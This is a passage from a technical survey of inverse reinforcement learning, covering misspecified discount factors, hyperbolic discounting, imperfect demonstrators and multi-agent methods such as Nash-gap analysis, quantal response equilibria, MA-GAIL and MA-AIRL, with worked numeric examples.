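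This happens because potential shaping leaves the reward partly undetermined. As in the earlier example with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, large shaping terms that cancel at one discount factor can outweigh the room reward at another. Wrong beliefs about transitions can cause a similar problem. If the learner believes that button 2 never fails, it can assign any reward to a failure, such as −1,000. If button 2 actually fails 1 per cent of the time, that penalty lowers the button's average reward by 10 per press, enough to make button 1 look better.

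These are worst cases, and restricting the reward can rule them out. If the reward in the two rooms depends only on the room, a wrong discount factor only changes the scale of the inferred reward. For an expert that presses button 2 in 90 per cent of cases, we infer y − x = 2.44 if we assume a discount factor of 0.9 and 4.39 if we assume 0.5, so Right is better under both assumptions.

Ordinary errors in the discount factor matter more when rewards arrive at different times. Suppose an expert is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a prize in ten steps. The prize is a reward of 2.87 if the expert's discount factor is 0.9, but 1.11 if it is 0.99. If the true factor is 0.9, a learner that assumes 0.99 would wrongly predict that the expert prefers an immediate reward of 2 to getting the prize immediately. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so such errors are likely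 in practice.

Skalse and Abate also proved that opposite rewards can produce very similar policies. In the two rooms, a soft-optimal expert presses button 2 in 50.2 per cent of cases if y − x is 0.01, and in 49.8 per cent if it is −0.01. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. But this expert is nearly indifferent between the rooms, and the distance does not measure how much reward is at stake.

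According to Skalse and Abate, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested several models of human bias in experiments and confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the reward. The errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

### Assuming a shorter horizon on purpose

A wrong discount factor can even help when recordings are scarce. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the expert's policy with the one that a learner gets by assuming a discount factor γ below the expert's γ₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss under the true reward and γ₀ is at most

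2R_max / (1 − γ)² × √( log(N M / 2δ) / (2n) ) + R_max (γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

Here n is the number of recorded state-action pairs, N the number of states and M the number of policies that are optimal for some reward at γ. The first term is the error from limited data, which grows with γ. The second is the error from planning with the wrong discount factor, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. With little data, the γ that best balances the two terms may be below γ₀.

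The bound is too loose to help choose γ. With 100 states, 4 actions, 1,000 recorded pairs, R_max = 1, γ₀ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 144 for γ = 0.9 and 5,400 for γ = 0.99, although no policy can lose more than 100. Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit of a short horizon to M growing with γ, which gives a learner with a longer horizon more policies to overfit with. But under their definition, M doesn't depend on γ, because the reward can be 1 for each of a policy's own actions and 0 for all others, which makes any deterministic policy optimal at every γ. The explanation may still hold for algorithms that allow fewer rewards.

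Xu and colleagues advise choosing γ by cross-validation, which means testing each candidate on recordings held back from training. They did this with Ng and Russell's linear program and with maximum entropy IRL, and the results on four tasks agreed with their analysis. Their findings are compatible with those of Skalse and Abate, who assume unlimited data and want the correct ranking of all policies, because Xu and colleagues want one good policy from a small sample.

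### Experts whose preferences change over time

So far the expert has weighted a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Behavioural studies suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. Hyperbolic discounters can change their minds simply because time passes, as Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

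In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits a step after that has a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so buying and exercising looks best. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

The expert's behaviour depends on how it deals with this conflict. A "resolute" expert sticks to its first plan and exercises. A "naïve" one buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A "sophisticated" one foresees this and never buys. Under a standard method that assumes exponential discounting and optimal choice, the naïve expert's behaviour is optimal only if buying a membership has a reward of at least zero, which would mean that the expert doesn't mind paying for a membership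 it doesn't use.

Knowing the expert's type and exactly how it discounts removes this error, but some ambiguity remains. Skalse and Abate considered noisy versions of all three types in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. In almost any such task, whatever the true reward is, another reward fits the behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies for an agent that discounts exponentially. Their proof excludes only the case where that agent's γ equals the weight the expert gives to the next step relative to the present, which is 1/2 in the gym example. Anyone who wants to help the gym member follow a consistent plan therefore can't determine the best plan from the member's behaviour alone.

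### Learning from demonstrators who are all imperfect

Assuming less about how experts choose is another way to reduce misspecification. Kim and colleagues assume only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total reward. They tested their method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, each of which moves an agent from its entrance to another square. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the rest. The researchers recorded 100 runs from each demonstrator, then used the inferred reward to measure how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy for that reward.

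As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 for the new method but barely changed for a maximum entropy method, from 0.564 to 0.550. The maximum entropy method assigns high reward to what demonstrators do often, and almost all of them walked past each portal. In a second test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. The shortfall reached 0.002 for the new method and 0.330 for maximum entropy.

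Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a small language model that learned to score answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer was a chain of calls to five tools, and each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. The maximum entropy method did so 32 per cent of the time on average across different numbers of demonstrators, which is worse than guessing.

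The limits on each demonstrator's shortfall are usually unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. A limit that is too tight excludes the true reward, and adding demonstrators can't bring it back.

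## What changes when several agents act at once?

The methods so far assume that the expert's environment responds to its actions with fixed probabilities. Roads, markets and board games contain other agents, who have their own rewards and adjust to what the expert does. The usual model for this is the Markov game, which generalises the MDP to several agents.

### Markov games and Nash equilibrium

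In a Markov game, n agents (also called players) share one state and choose their actions at the same time. When the agents take joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s, the next state is s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and agent i receives its own reward Rᵢ(s, a), which can depend on every agent's action. Agent i follows a policy πᵢ, and π₋ᵢ denotes the other agents' policies. With n = 1, the game is an ordinary MDP.

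An agent in a game has no best policy in isolation, because what is best depends on π₋ᵢ. A best response is a policy that earns agent i as much as possible against particular policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest, so that no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The Nash gap is the most that any agent could gain by such a change:

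NashGap(π) = max over agents i of [ max over πᵢ′ of Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ]

Here Vᵢ(π) is agent i's value from the start. The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

Each of the five assumptions of the standard setting now needs a replacement or a qualification.

- **One decision-maker.** There are n of them, and the learner looks for n reward functions. Each covers joint actions, so if three agents have five actions each, one agent's reward has 125 entries per state instead of five.
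- **Transition rules that do not react.** T is still fixed, but the odds that agent i faces after its own action depend on π₋ᵢ and shift whenever another agent changes its policy.
- **Known transitions.** The learner needs T for every joint action, including combinations that the agents never play.
- **A fixed reward.** Each agent's reward stays fixed, but its behaviour can change anyway because somebody else's did. A change in behaviour is therefore no longer a sign that preferences have changed or that the model is wrong.
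- **Optimal choice.** Equilibrium takes its place. This is a stronger assumption, since the agents must not only choose well but also choose well against what the others actually do.

### When the other agents count as environment

Suppose the other agents' policies are fixed. Averaging over their actions gives

T̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

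where both sums run over all joint actions of the others. These are the transitions and the reward of an ordinary MDP, the one that π₋ᵢ induces for agent i. At a Nash equilibrium, agent i's policy is optimal in this MDP, so every single-agent method applies, once for each agent. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used this reduction to turn one problem with n agents into n problems with one agent.

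The reduction is exact as long as the other agents keep the same policies. In that case, an inferred R̄ᵢ predicts agent i's behavior correctly and can be used to train a replacement for it. But R̄ᵢ averages over what the other agents did, so it can mislead once they act differently.

In a game with one state, two players repeatedly choose A or B. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. We observe both players choosing B every time. This is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. In player 1's induced MDP, A earns 0 and B earns 1, so single-agent IRL yields the conclusion, correct for this MDP, that player 1 does better with B.

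Now player 2 switches to A. A learner that treats the inferred reward as player 1's preferences predicts that player 1 will stay with B, but B now earns player 1 nothing and A earns 2. The learner credits action B with a benefit that came from player 2, much as the learner using log π credited the button with a benefit that came from its destination, a mistake that showed up after the two rooms were rewired.

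From the recordings, we can infer only that R₁(B, B) ≥ R₁(A, B), where player 1's action is written first. Player 1's response when player 2 switches to A depends on R₁(A, A) and R₁(B, A), and rounds of (B, B) don't constrain either value, however many we record.

### Equilibria with different values

All optimal policies of an MDP have the same value. A learner that recovers the true reward and solves the forward problem therefore does as well as an optimal expert, whichever optimal policy its solver returns. In a game, however, different equilibria can have different values. The game above has three equilibria: both players choose A and earn 2 per round, both choose B and earn 1, or each chooses A with probability 1/3 and earns 2/3 on average. Someone who knew the payoffs exactly still couldn't tell which to expect. If the agents are trained separately, player 1 may take its policy from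 the first equilibrium and player 2 from the second, in which case both earn 0. In an MDP, one can combine optimal policies state by state without losing any value.

So the reward doesn't determine the behaviour, and the behaviour leaves much more of the reward open than it does with a single agent. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a version of the stag hunt, a standard game about cooperation. Two hunters each go after a stag or a hare, and catching the stag takes both of them. Suppose we see both hunt the stag. This shows only that neither would gain by switching to the hare while the other hunts the stag. The other payoffs can be anything, including those in the last two columns of this table, which lists hunter 1 first.

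| Choices | A typical stag hunt | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Equilibria without randomising | both stag, both hare | both stag | all except both hare |

In the first alternative, the stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so the hunters have no coordination problem. In the second, a hunter can go after the hare without losing anything, but its companion then loses 3, and if both go after the hare the result is disastrous. These are three different games, and the observed behaviour is an equilibrium in each.

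In the single-agent case, each feasible reward is a shaping term for each state, minus a loss ζ ≥ 0 for each action the expert avoids. When several agents play an equilibrium without randomising, the same formula holds for agent i wherever all the others take their equilibrium actions. Agent i's reward is unrestricted wherever any of the others deviates. (The formula in Freihaut and Ramponi's February 2025 text also ties these unrestricted rewards to the shaping term, but their stag hunt example correctly treats them as free.) With one state and five actions, a single agent has five rewards, all of which appear in the inequalities that define the feasible set. With three agents who each have five actions, agent i has 125 rewards, of which five appear in the inequalities and the other 120 can take any value.

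Freihaut and Ramponi also consider a narrower set, which keeps only the rewards under which *every* equilibrium of the true game is still an equilibrium. In the stag hunt this would exclude both alternatives, because neither has an equilibrium in which both hunt hares. But the learner would have to know all the equilibria of a game whose payoffs it is trying to find. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general.

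### Why matching the expert's value is not enough

Single-agent theory mostly judges a learned policy by its value gap, which is how much less reward it earns than the expert. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, argue that this is the wrong measure when agents can choose for themselves. They consider a mediator, such as a navigation app, that learns from recordings to recommend actions to a group. If all drivers obey, a value gap of zero means that each is as well off as under the expert's recommendations. But a driver may see a better route and take it. Tang and colleagues therefore compare regrets. Regret is the most that any agent could gain by departing from its recommendations while the others follow theirs. When each agent has an independent policy and can deviate in any way, this regret is called the Nash gap.

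With one agent, the two measures coincide. The highest total the agent could earn is the same whether we start from the learned policy or the expert's, so it cancels when we subtract one regret from the other. With several agents, it doesn't cancel, because what one agent could earn by deviating depends on how the others would react.

For example, suppose player 1 chooses between Left and Right, and both players then spend 100 steps in the chosen room. In Left, player 1 earns 1 per step. In Right, player 2 decides at each step whether player 1 gets 0 or 2, and player 2's own reward is always zero. The expert player 2 would always choose 0, so the expert player 1 goes Left, and the recordings contain nothing about Right. A learner could match the recordings perfectly and still have its player 2 choose 2 in Right. The value gap would be zero, but player 1 could gain 100 by switching to Right.

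Tang and colleagues proved that even when the learner reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly, so that the value gap is zero for every possible reward, the regret gap can grow in proportion to the number of steps H. The learner doesn't know how the expert would have responded to a deviation that never occurred. It has to get this information from recordings that cover every state, or from an expert who answers questions about unvisited states.

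Practising in the environment doesn't supply this information. The upper bound on the value gap is of order εH for IRL over joint policies and εH² for cloning, where ε is each method's training error. For the regret gap, IRL loses this advantage because both bounds are of order εuH/β, where u limits the loss from a single deviation and β is how often the expert visits its rarest state. Tang and colleagues found examples that reach these bounds. If the rarest state accounts for one step in 10,000, the factor 1/β is 10,000.

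*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows more exactly when imitators of a Nash equilibrium are exploitable, meaning that some agent can gain by deviating. If the expert visits every state and the learner matches its state-action frequencies exactly, the learner recovers the equilibrium. Matching only the state frequencies is not enough, even if the expert visits every state. In the paper's three-state example, a policy that matches only the state frequencies has a Nash gap of at least (5/3)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, the gap is at least 16.7, and the largest possible gap is 20.

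Real learners never match exactly. One would like to know the smallest Nash gap that a given matching error allows, but Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr proved that computing it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, even in a one-shot game with two players and known payoffs. A guarantee in the other direction is available if each expert policy is dominant, meaning that it is a best response whatever the others do. The Nash gap is then at most

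2nε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest cloning error of any agent, averaged over the states the experts visit. For two agents and γ = 0.9, this is 400ε, so an error of 0.01 limits the gap to 4 out of a possible 20.

Dominance is a strong condition, and the game with A and B doesn't meet it. For games without dominance, the bound has an extra term for how far the best responses move when the other agents' policies change by ε. In the game with A and B, B remains player 1's best response as long as player 2 chooses A less than a third of the time, so small errors around (B, B) don't change it. In other games, a tiny error in a rarely visited state can reverse the best response. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier bound that doesn't require dominance either, but according to Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, that bound contains a coefficient that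 is intractable in general and can be infinite.

### How many observations are needed

Freihaut and Ramponi also gave the first sample bound for feasible sets in Markov games, using the Nash gap as the measure of error. The learner has a simulator that it can query about any state and joint action, and the agents play an equilibrium without randomising. If it spreads its queries evenly, the total number it needs is at most about

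γ² R_max² S × k₁k₂…kₙ / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

leaving out constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states, kᵢ the number of actions of agent i and ε the tolerated Nash gap. With one agent and the same discount factor in both environments, Metelli and colleagues' bound for evenly spread queries gives the same expression with a single k. The cost of having several agents is therefore the product of all their action counts, which is exponential in the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 9.8 million joint actions. At 810,000 queries for each, as in the earlier single-agent example, that makes about 8 trillion queries per state. This number is sufficient, but Freihaut and Ramponi did not prove that it is necessary.

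The product comes from the transitions, which the learner has to estimate for every joint action. In a one-shot game there are none, and the picture is much better. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, studied two players with k actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1. If every action that a player uses at all has a probability of at least p, and the players are exactly in equilibrium, the number of observed rounds needed is of order

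log(1/δ)/p + (k + log(1/δ))/ε²

up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and the true set and δ the chance of failure. No method can do better. The number grows with k and not with k², because the learner only has to estimate two lists of k frequencies.

Without a minimum probability p, no finite number of rounds is enough. Suppose player 2 always chooses B. If player 1 also always chooses B, the feasible payoffs satisfy R₁(B, B) ≥ R₁(A, B). If player 1 instead chooses A once in a million rounds, an exact equilibrium requires the two payoffs to be equal, since player 1 would otherwise never choose the worse action. Distinguishing these cases takes a very large number of rounds, yet their feasible sets are far apart. Barbara and colleagues show that the problem becomes learnable again if we assume only that each player is within α of its best response.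 The number of rounds needed is then of order (k + log(1/δ))/(αε²) when ε is small, so a stricter standard of rationality (a smaller α) requires more rounds.

### Does entropy make the equilibrium unique?

With an entropy bonus, a single agent has exactly one soft-optimal policy for each reward. The counterpart of this policy in games is the quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995. In a QRE, each agent's policy is soft-optimal in the MDP that the other agents' policies induce. Freihaut and Ramponi recommend entropy regularisation because, they say, it leaves only one equilibrium and so removes the selection problem.

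The QRE is unique only in some games. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, state that it is unique in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, whether the game is one-shot or Markov. *Asynchronous Gradient Play in Zero-Sum Multi-agent Games* (2022) reports the same for zero-sum polymatrix games, in which many players play separate two-player games with their neighbours and all payoffs add up to zero.

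Games of coordination are different. In the game with A and B, suppose each player chooses A with probability p. Then A earns 2p on average and B earns 1 − p, so a QRE must satisfy

log( p / (1 − p) ) = (3p − 1)/σ

where σ is the weight on entropy. For σ = 0.25 this has three solutions, with p at 2.4, 23.5 and 99.97 per cent. They are blurred versions of the three Nash equilibria, and the selection problem is as bad as before. Only when σ rises above about 0.32 does a single solution remain. At σ = 1, it has both players choosing A 80 per cent of the time.

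*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) defines such a threshold, the critical temperature, for two-player, two-action coordination games. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) finds the same pattern in the stag hunt and in larger games, where a single attracting QRE remains once exploration is large. Entropy can also add ambiguity, since some games with only one Nash equilibrium have several rest points when the players learn with an entropy bonus (*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, 2011).

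A learner can't check in advance which side of the threshold it is on, because the threshold depends on the payoffs it is trying to infer. A large σ also rules out behaviour that we may want to explain. For example, at σ = 1, two players with these payoffs would never settle on B.

Entropy does help in another way, whether or not the equilibrium is unique. Soft-optimal agents try every action now and then, so the learner sees more of the game. Freihaut and Ramponi show this with the stag hunt that pays 3, 1 and 0. With entropy weights of 2 for hunter 1 and 1 for hunter 2, the hunters choose the stag 78 and 89 per cent of the time. Suppose the learner knows these weights and knows that the payoffs are symmetric. Let u be the advantage of the stag when the other hunter chooses the stag, and w the advantage of the hare when the other chooses the hare. Then

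0.89u − 0.11w = 2 × log(0.78/0.22) ≈ 2.53

0.78u − 0.22w = log(0.89/0.11) ≈ 2.09

which gives u ≈ 3 and w ≈ 1, the true values. Both alternative games from the table are ruled out. The four payoffs themselves remain unknown, but u and w are enough to work out how each hunter would respond to any policy of the other.

Without the assumption of symmetry, the learner would have only one equation for each hunter's two unknowns. The same problem arises in general because each agent's policy gives probabilities only for its own actions, while its reward depends on the combination of all agents' actions, and there are many more combinations. Cao and colleagues' formula for a single soft-optimal expert still applies to the induced MDP, but it yields only R̄ᵢ, the agent's reward averaged over the other agents' actions.

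Estimating soft-optimal behaviour also requires many samples. Freihaut and Ramponi's sample bound for this case has the same form as the one above, with an extra factor of 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest probability of any action. For Δ = 0.1, this factor multiplies the bound by 10,000.

### When observed play identifies the rewards

To get a unique answer, the learner needs further restrictions. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, combine two of them for a one-shot game. The game is zero-sum, so one payoff table describes both players, and each entry of the table is a weighted sum of d known features. If the players have m and n actions, taking the logarithms of their action probabilities gives m − 1 equations for one player and n − 1 for the other, all linear in the weights. The weights are identifiable exactly when

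rank of the m + n − 2 stacked equations = d

so there can be at most m + n − 2 features. A 10 × 10 game has 100 payoffs but only 18 equations, and without features the problem is hopeless.

The smallest case shows what the rank condition demands of the players. Let player 1 win θ₁ from player 2 if both choose A and θ₂ if both choose B, with 0 otherwise, and let μ and ν be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose A. For σ = 1, the equations are

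νθ₁ − (1 − ν)θ₂ = log( μ / (1 − μ) )

μθ₁ − (1 − μ)θ₂ = −log( ν / (1 − ν) )

The equations have a unique solution for θ₁ and θ₂ unless μ = ν. For θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1, the players choose A 52.2 and 36.2 per cent of the time, and solving the equations with these frequencies gives back 2 and 1. But if θ₁ and θ₂ are equal, both players choose A half of the time whatever the size of the stakes, so nobody can infer that size from their play.

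Liao and colleagues extend the method to Markov games, where the equations apply to the action values in each state, and assume that σ is known. Virk and colleagues instead estimate σ along with the weights. They prove that this works exactly when the rank condition holds, the players do not choose uniformly at random, and the overall size of the weights is known. The size must be known because doubling σ and all the payoffs together leaves behaviour unchanged, as with the confidence parameter in Bayesian IRL. If the assumed size is wrong, the relative weights are still correct.

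These results depend on zero-sum payoffs. In games where interests partly coincide, some researchers no longer try to recover the true rewards. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from recorded social behaviour, returns one reward per agent that is compatible with the recordings but may not be the true one.

### Changing the other agent's policy

A learner can take part in the game as well as observe it. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies repeated two-player games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower gives a soft-optimal response. The leader tries to infer the follower's reward well enough to choose the best policy to commit to.

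In the game with A and B, let player 2 lead and player 1 follow. A leader that always commits to B learns how much the follower prefers B to A when the leader plays B, but nothing about how the follower would respond to A. When σ is small, committing to A earns the leader almost 2 per round if the follower switches to A, and almost nothing if the follower stays with B. A leader that randomises with fixed probabilities has the same problem, because it observes a single average of the follower's two preferences. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi proved that in some games, even with unlimited data, no fixed policy for collecting it can guarantee with a probability above one half that the leader's final commitment comes within a certain distance of the best one.

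The leader can solve this by varying its commitment. If it plays A in some rounds and B in others, it observes each preference separately. This is like watching an expert before and after the two rooms are rewired, except that the leader makes the change itself. When the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d features, an algorithm that picks the most informative commitment each round falls short of the best commitment by order √(d/K) after K rounds, and no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with how strongly the follower reacts to its reward. In a simulation of rangers and poachers, the algorithm roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, including some that could sample from the game's equilibrium. The theory covers two players who repeat a one-shot game. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi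 leave open how a leader should explore when its actions also change the state.

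## How were the single-agent algorithms adapted to several agents?

Each main single-agent method has at least one multi-agent counterpart. The counterparts keep much of the original, but they must replace the assumption that the expert acts well according to its own reward.

| Single-agent method | Multi-agent version | What replaces optimality | Main new assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | Central controller (2010) | Best joint action for a weighted sum of rewards | Agents cooperate, with known weights |
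| Linear programming | Decentralised agents (2012) | Nash equilibrium | Learner knows every policy |
| Bayesian IRL | Zero-sum games (2014) | Minimax play | Two players with opposite rewards |
| Maximum entropy | Inverse correlated equilibrium (2011) | Low regret | One-shot game with known features |
| GAIL | Multi-agent GAIL (2018) | Nash equilibrium | Only one equilibrium |
| AIRL | MA-AIRL (2019) | Logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium | Experts play this equilibrium |
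| IQ-Learn | MAMQL (2025) | Soft-optimal response to the others' policies | Finite set of actions |
| Inverse temporal-difference learning | MA-UITD (2026) | Soft response to a belief about the others | Beliefs match recorded behaviour |

### Linear programming with and without a controller

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept Ng and Russell's linear program and avoided the question of equilibrium. They assume that a central controller picks the joint action that is best for a weighted sum of the agents' rewards. This leaves only one decision-maker, so the game is an MDP with joint actions. The controller maximises the average reward per step instead of a discounted total, and the optimality condition becomes

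(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − P_a₁)⁻¹ (w₁θ₁ + … + w_Mθ_M) ≥ 0, for every other joint action a

Here M is the number of agents, wᵢ is agent i's weight, and θᵢ lists the agent's reward in each state minus its long-run average reward. The inverse doesn't exist without discounting, because every row of P_a₁ sums to 1. Natarajan and colleagues therefore multiply P_a₁ by a number slightly below 1 inside the inverse.

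The controller model can get the rewards badly wrong when agents choose for themselves. In the game with A and B, each player earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. If both always choose B, the model implies that their total reward for (B, B) is at least as high as for (A, A), but the true totals are 2 for (B, B) and 4 for (A, A). The players stay with B only because neither gains by switching alone.

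The experiment simulated a road network with four traffic signals, each an agent with 81 states and four settings. The joint problem would have had about 43 million states, so Natarajan and colleagues gave the signals equal weights and solved a separate linear program for each. The experts followed hand-written rules, such as giving priority to a busy highway. The number of waiting cars kept growing under these rules, but a controller trained on the inferred rewards held it nearly constant.

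Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the learner found the correct reward, but the hand-written rules had no specified reward to compare it with. The linear program also makes the expert's rules optimal for the inferred rewards, at least under the estimated transitions, so the gain is unlikely to come from optimising those rewards better. The gain may instead have come from the learned controller choosing its settings partly at random, which gave every direction a green light now and then.

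Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems*, dropped the controller and assumed that the agents play a Nash equilibrium. If the learner knows every agent's policy, it can take each agent in turn, hold the other agents' policies fixed, and solve a program very similar to Ng and Russell's. Cooperation is the special case in which all agents share one reward. In the example of the two players who always choose B, this method allows the true payoffs.

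The policies are usually unknown, so the learner has to estimate them. Fu and colleagues, who used the same reduction, bounded the effect of such errors. Suppose the total variation distance between each agent's estimated and true action probabilities is at most c in every state. The gap between an agent's learned return and the expert's then grows by at most

2 R_max N c / (1 − γ)²

where N is the number of agents. For two agents, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and c = 0.01, this is 4 out of a possible total of 10.

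### A prior over zero-sum games

*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) adapted the Bayesian approach to two-player zero-sum games, where one payoff table describes both players. The choice among equilibria matters less in these games because all equilibria have the same value.

Lin and colleagues assume that the learner sees both players' complete policies and that these are minimax policies, meaning that each maximizes the total reward its player can guarantee against any opponent. In each state, player 1's policy must earn at least the state's value V whatever player 2 does, and player 2's policy must limit player 1 to at most V. These conditions are linear in the rewards, as Ng and Russell's were.

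In Ramachandran and Amir's version, a reward that made the expert's action look bad still had some probability. Here the likelihood is 1 if the observed policies are minimax for a reward and 0 otherwise, provided that each reward has only one pair of minimax policies. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to the rewards that pass the test. With a Gaussian prior of mean μ and covariance Σ, the most probable reward solves

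minimise (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ), subject to the minimax conditions

This is a convex problem, so a solver finds the best answer reliably. But the answer depends heavily on the prior. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, so with a prior centred on zero, the solver returns zero whatever the players did. The assumption of a single minimax pair excludes the zero reward, but the inequalities don't enforce that assumption.

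Lin and colleagues tested the method on a simplified soccer game. An agent that used the learned rewards had no chance of winning when the priors were weakest, but with the strongest priors the learned rewards were essentially as good as the true ones. The priors' covariances, which indicate which payoffs tend to be high or low together, mattered more than their means.

### Maximum entropy and correlated play

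Nash equilibrium assumes that players randomise independently, but real players may coordinate. Suppose the players in the game with A and B follow a shared signal, so that both choose A in half of the rounds and both choose B in the other half. A learner that treats their choices as independent would predict mismatches in half of the rounds. It would also reject the true payoffs, because under them a rational player would never choose B against an independent partner who chooses A half of the time. A would earn 1 on average and B would earn 0.5.

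In a correlated equilibrium, the signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by departing from that recommendation. In the example, a player who is told to choose B knows that the other will choose B too, and therefore follows the recommendation.

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, combined this idea with maximum entropy for one-shot games. Let σ(a) be the probability of joint action a, and let f be a rule that changes player i's action, such as "choose A whenever the signal recommends B". Player i's regret for not using f is

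Σ σ(a) [uᵢ(f(a)) − uᵢ(a)], summing over all joint actions a

where uᵢ is a weighted sum of known features. The learner doesn't know the weights, so it requires that, for every possible choice of weights, the largest regret under its predicted behaviour be no greater than under the observed behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching dealt with unknown weights in a similar way. Among the distributions that meet this requirement, the method selects the one with the highest entropy. The players don't have to be in equilibrium, but they must prefer outcomes with less regret.

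A player with ten actions has 10 billion possible rules f, so checking them all is impractical. The extended 2013 version of *Computational Rationalization* shows that checking only the rules that replace one action with one other is enough. There are 90 of these, and the largest regret over all rules is at most ten times the largest over these 90. The experiments include a synthetic routing game and hotel chains' decisions to enter markets in Texas. The aim is to predict behaviour, and the hotel data contain no true reward for comparison.

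### Multi-agent GAIL

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* covers general Markov games, which have states and transitions, unlike one-shot games. Each agent gets its own policy and a discriminator that compares that agent's behaviour with the matching expert's. The derivation treats the Nash conditions as constraints, and a particular choice of Lagrange multipliers turns the problem into GAIL-style training. The derivation requires the game to have only one equilibrium.

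As in GAIL, the discriminators stop being informative about the rewards once the agents match the experts, so the results concern imitation.

Fu and colleagues tested multi-agent GAIL in Keep-Away, where one agent tries to reach a landmark and an adversary pushes it away. They used the true rewards to estimate the most that either agent could gain by changing its policy. This gain was 0.033 for multi-agent GAIL, 0.032 for behavioural cloning, 0.011 for the experts and 41.3 for random policies. Adversarial training therefore had no advantage over cloning here. The gain was 0.067 for their own method, which reduces the game to single-agent problems without having to solve the whole game. They consider the three methods roughly equivalent, although the agent seeking the landmark scored −6.50 with their method, compared with −3.84 for the expert.

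### MA-AIRL and its equilibrium

In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) sought to recover the agents' rewards, as AIRL does for one agent. AIRL uses a maximum-entropy model, in which agents occasionally make bad choices. Nash equilibrium fits this model poorly because it assumes that each agent always responds optimally to the others. The quantal response equilibrium allows bad choices, but it is defined only as the solution to a set of equations, so it gives no explicit formula for the probability of a recording. The learner would need such a formula to maximise that probability.

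Yu and colleagues therefore defined the logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium. In a one-shot game it works as follows:

1. Start with any joint action.
2. Let one agent redraw its action while the others keep theirs. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(λ × the agent's reward), given the others' current actions.
3. Do the same for the next agent, and keep going round.

The process settles into a single long-run distribution over joint actions, which is the equilibrium. A larger λ means more careful agents. For a Markov game with a fixed number of steps, the construction works backwards from the last step, adding the expected future reward and entropy to the reward at each step.

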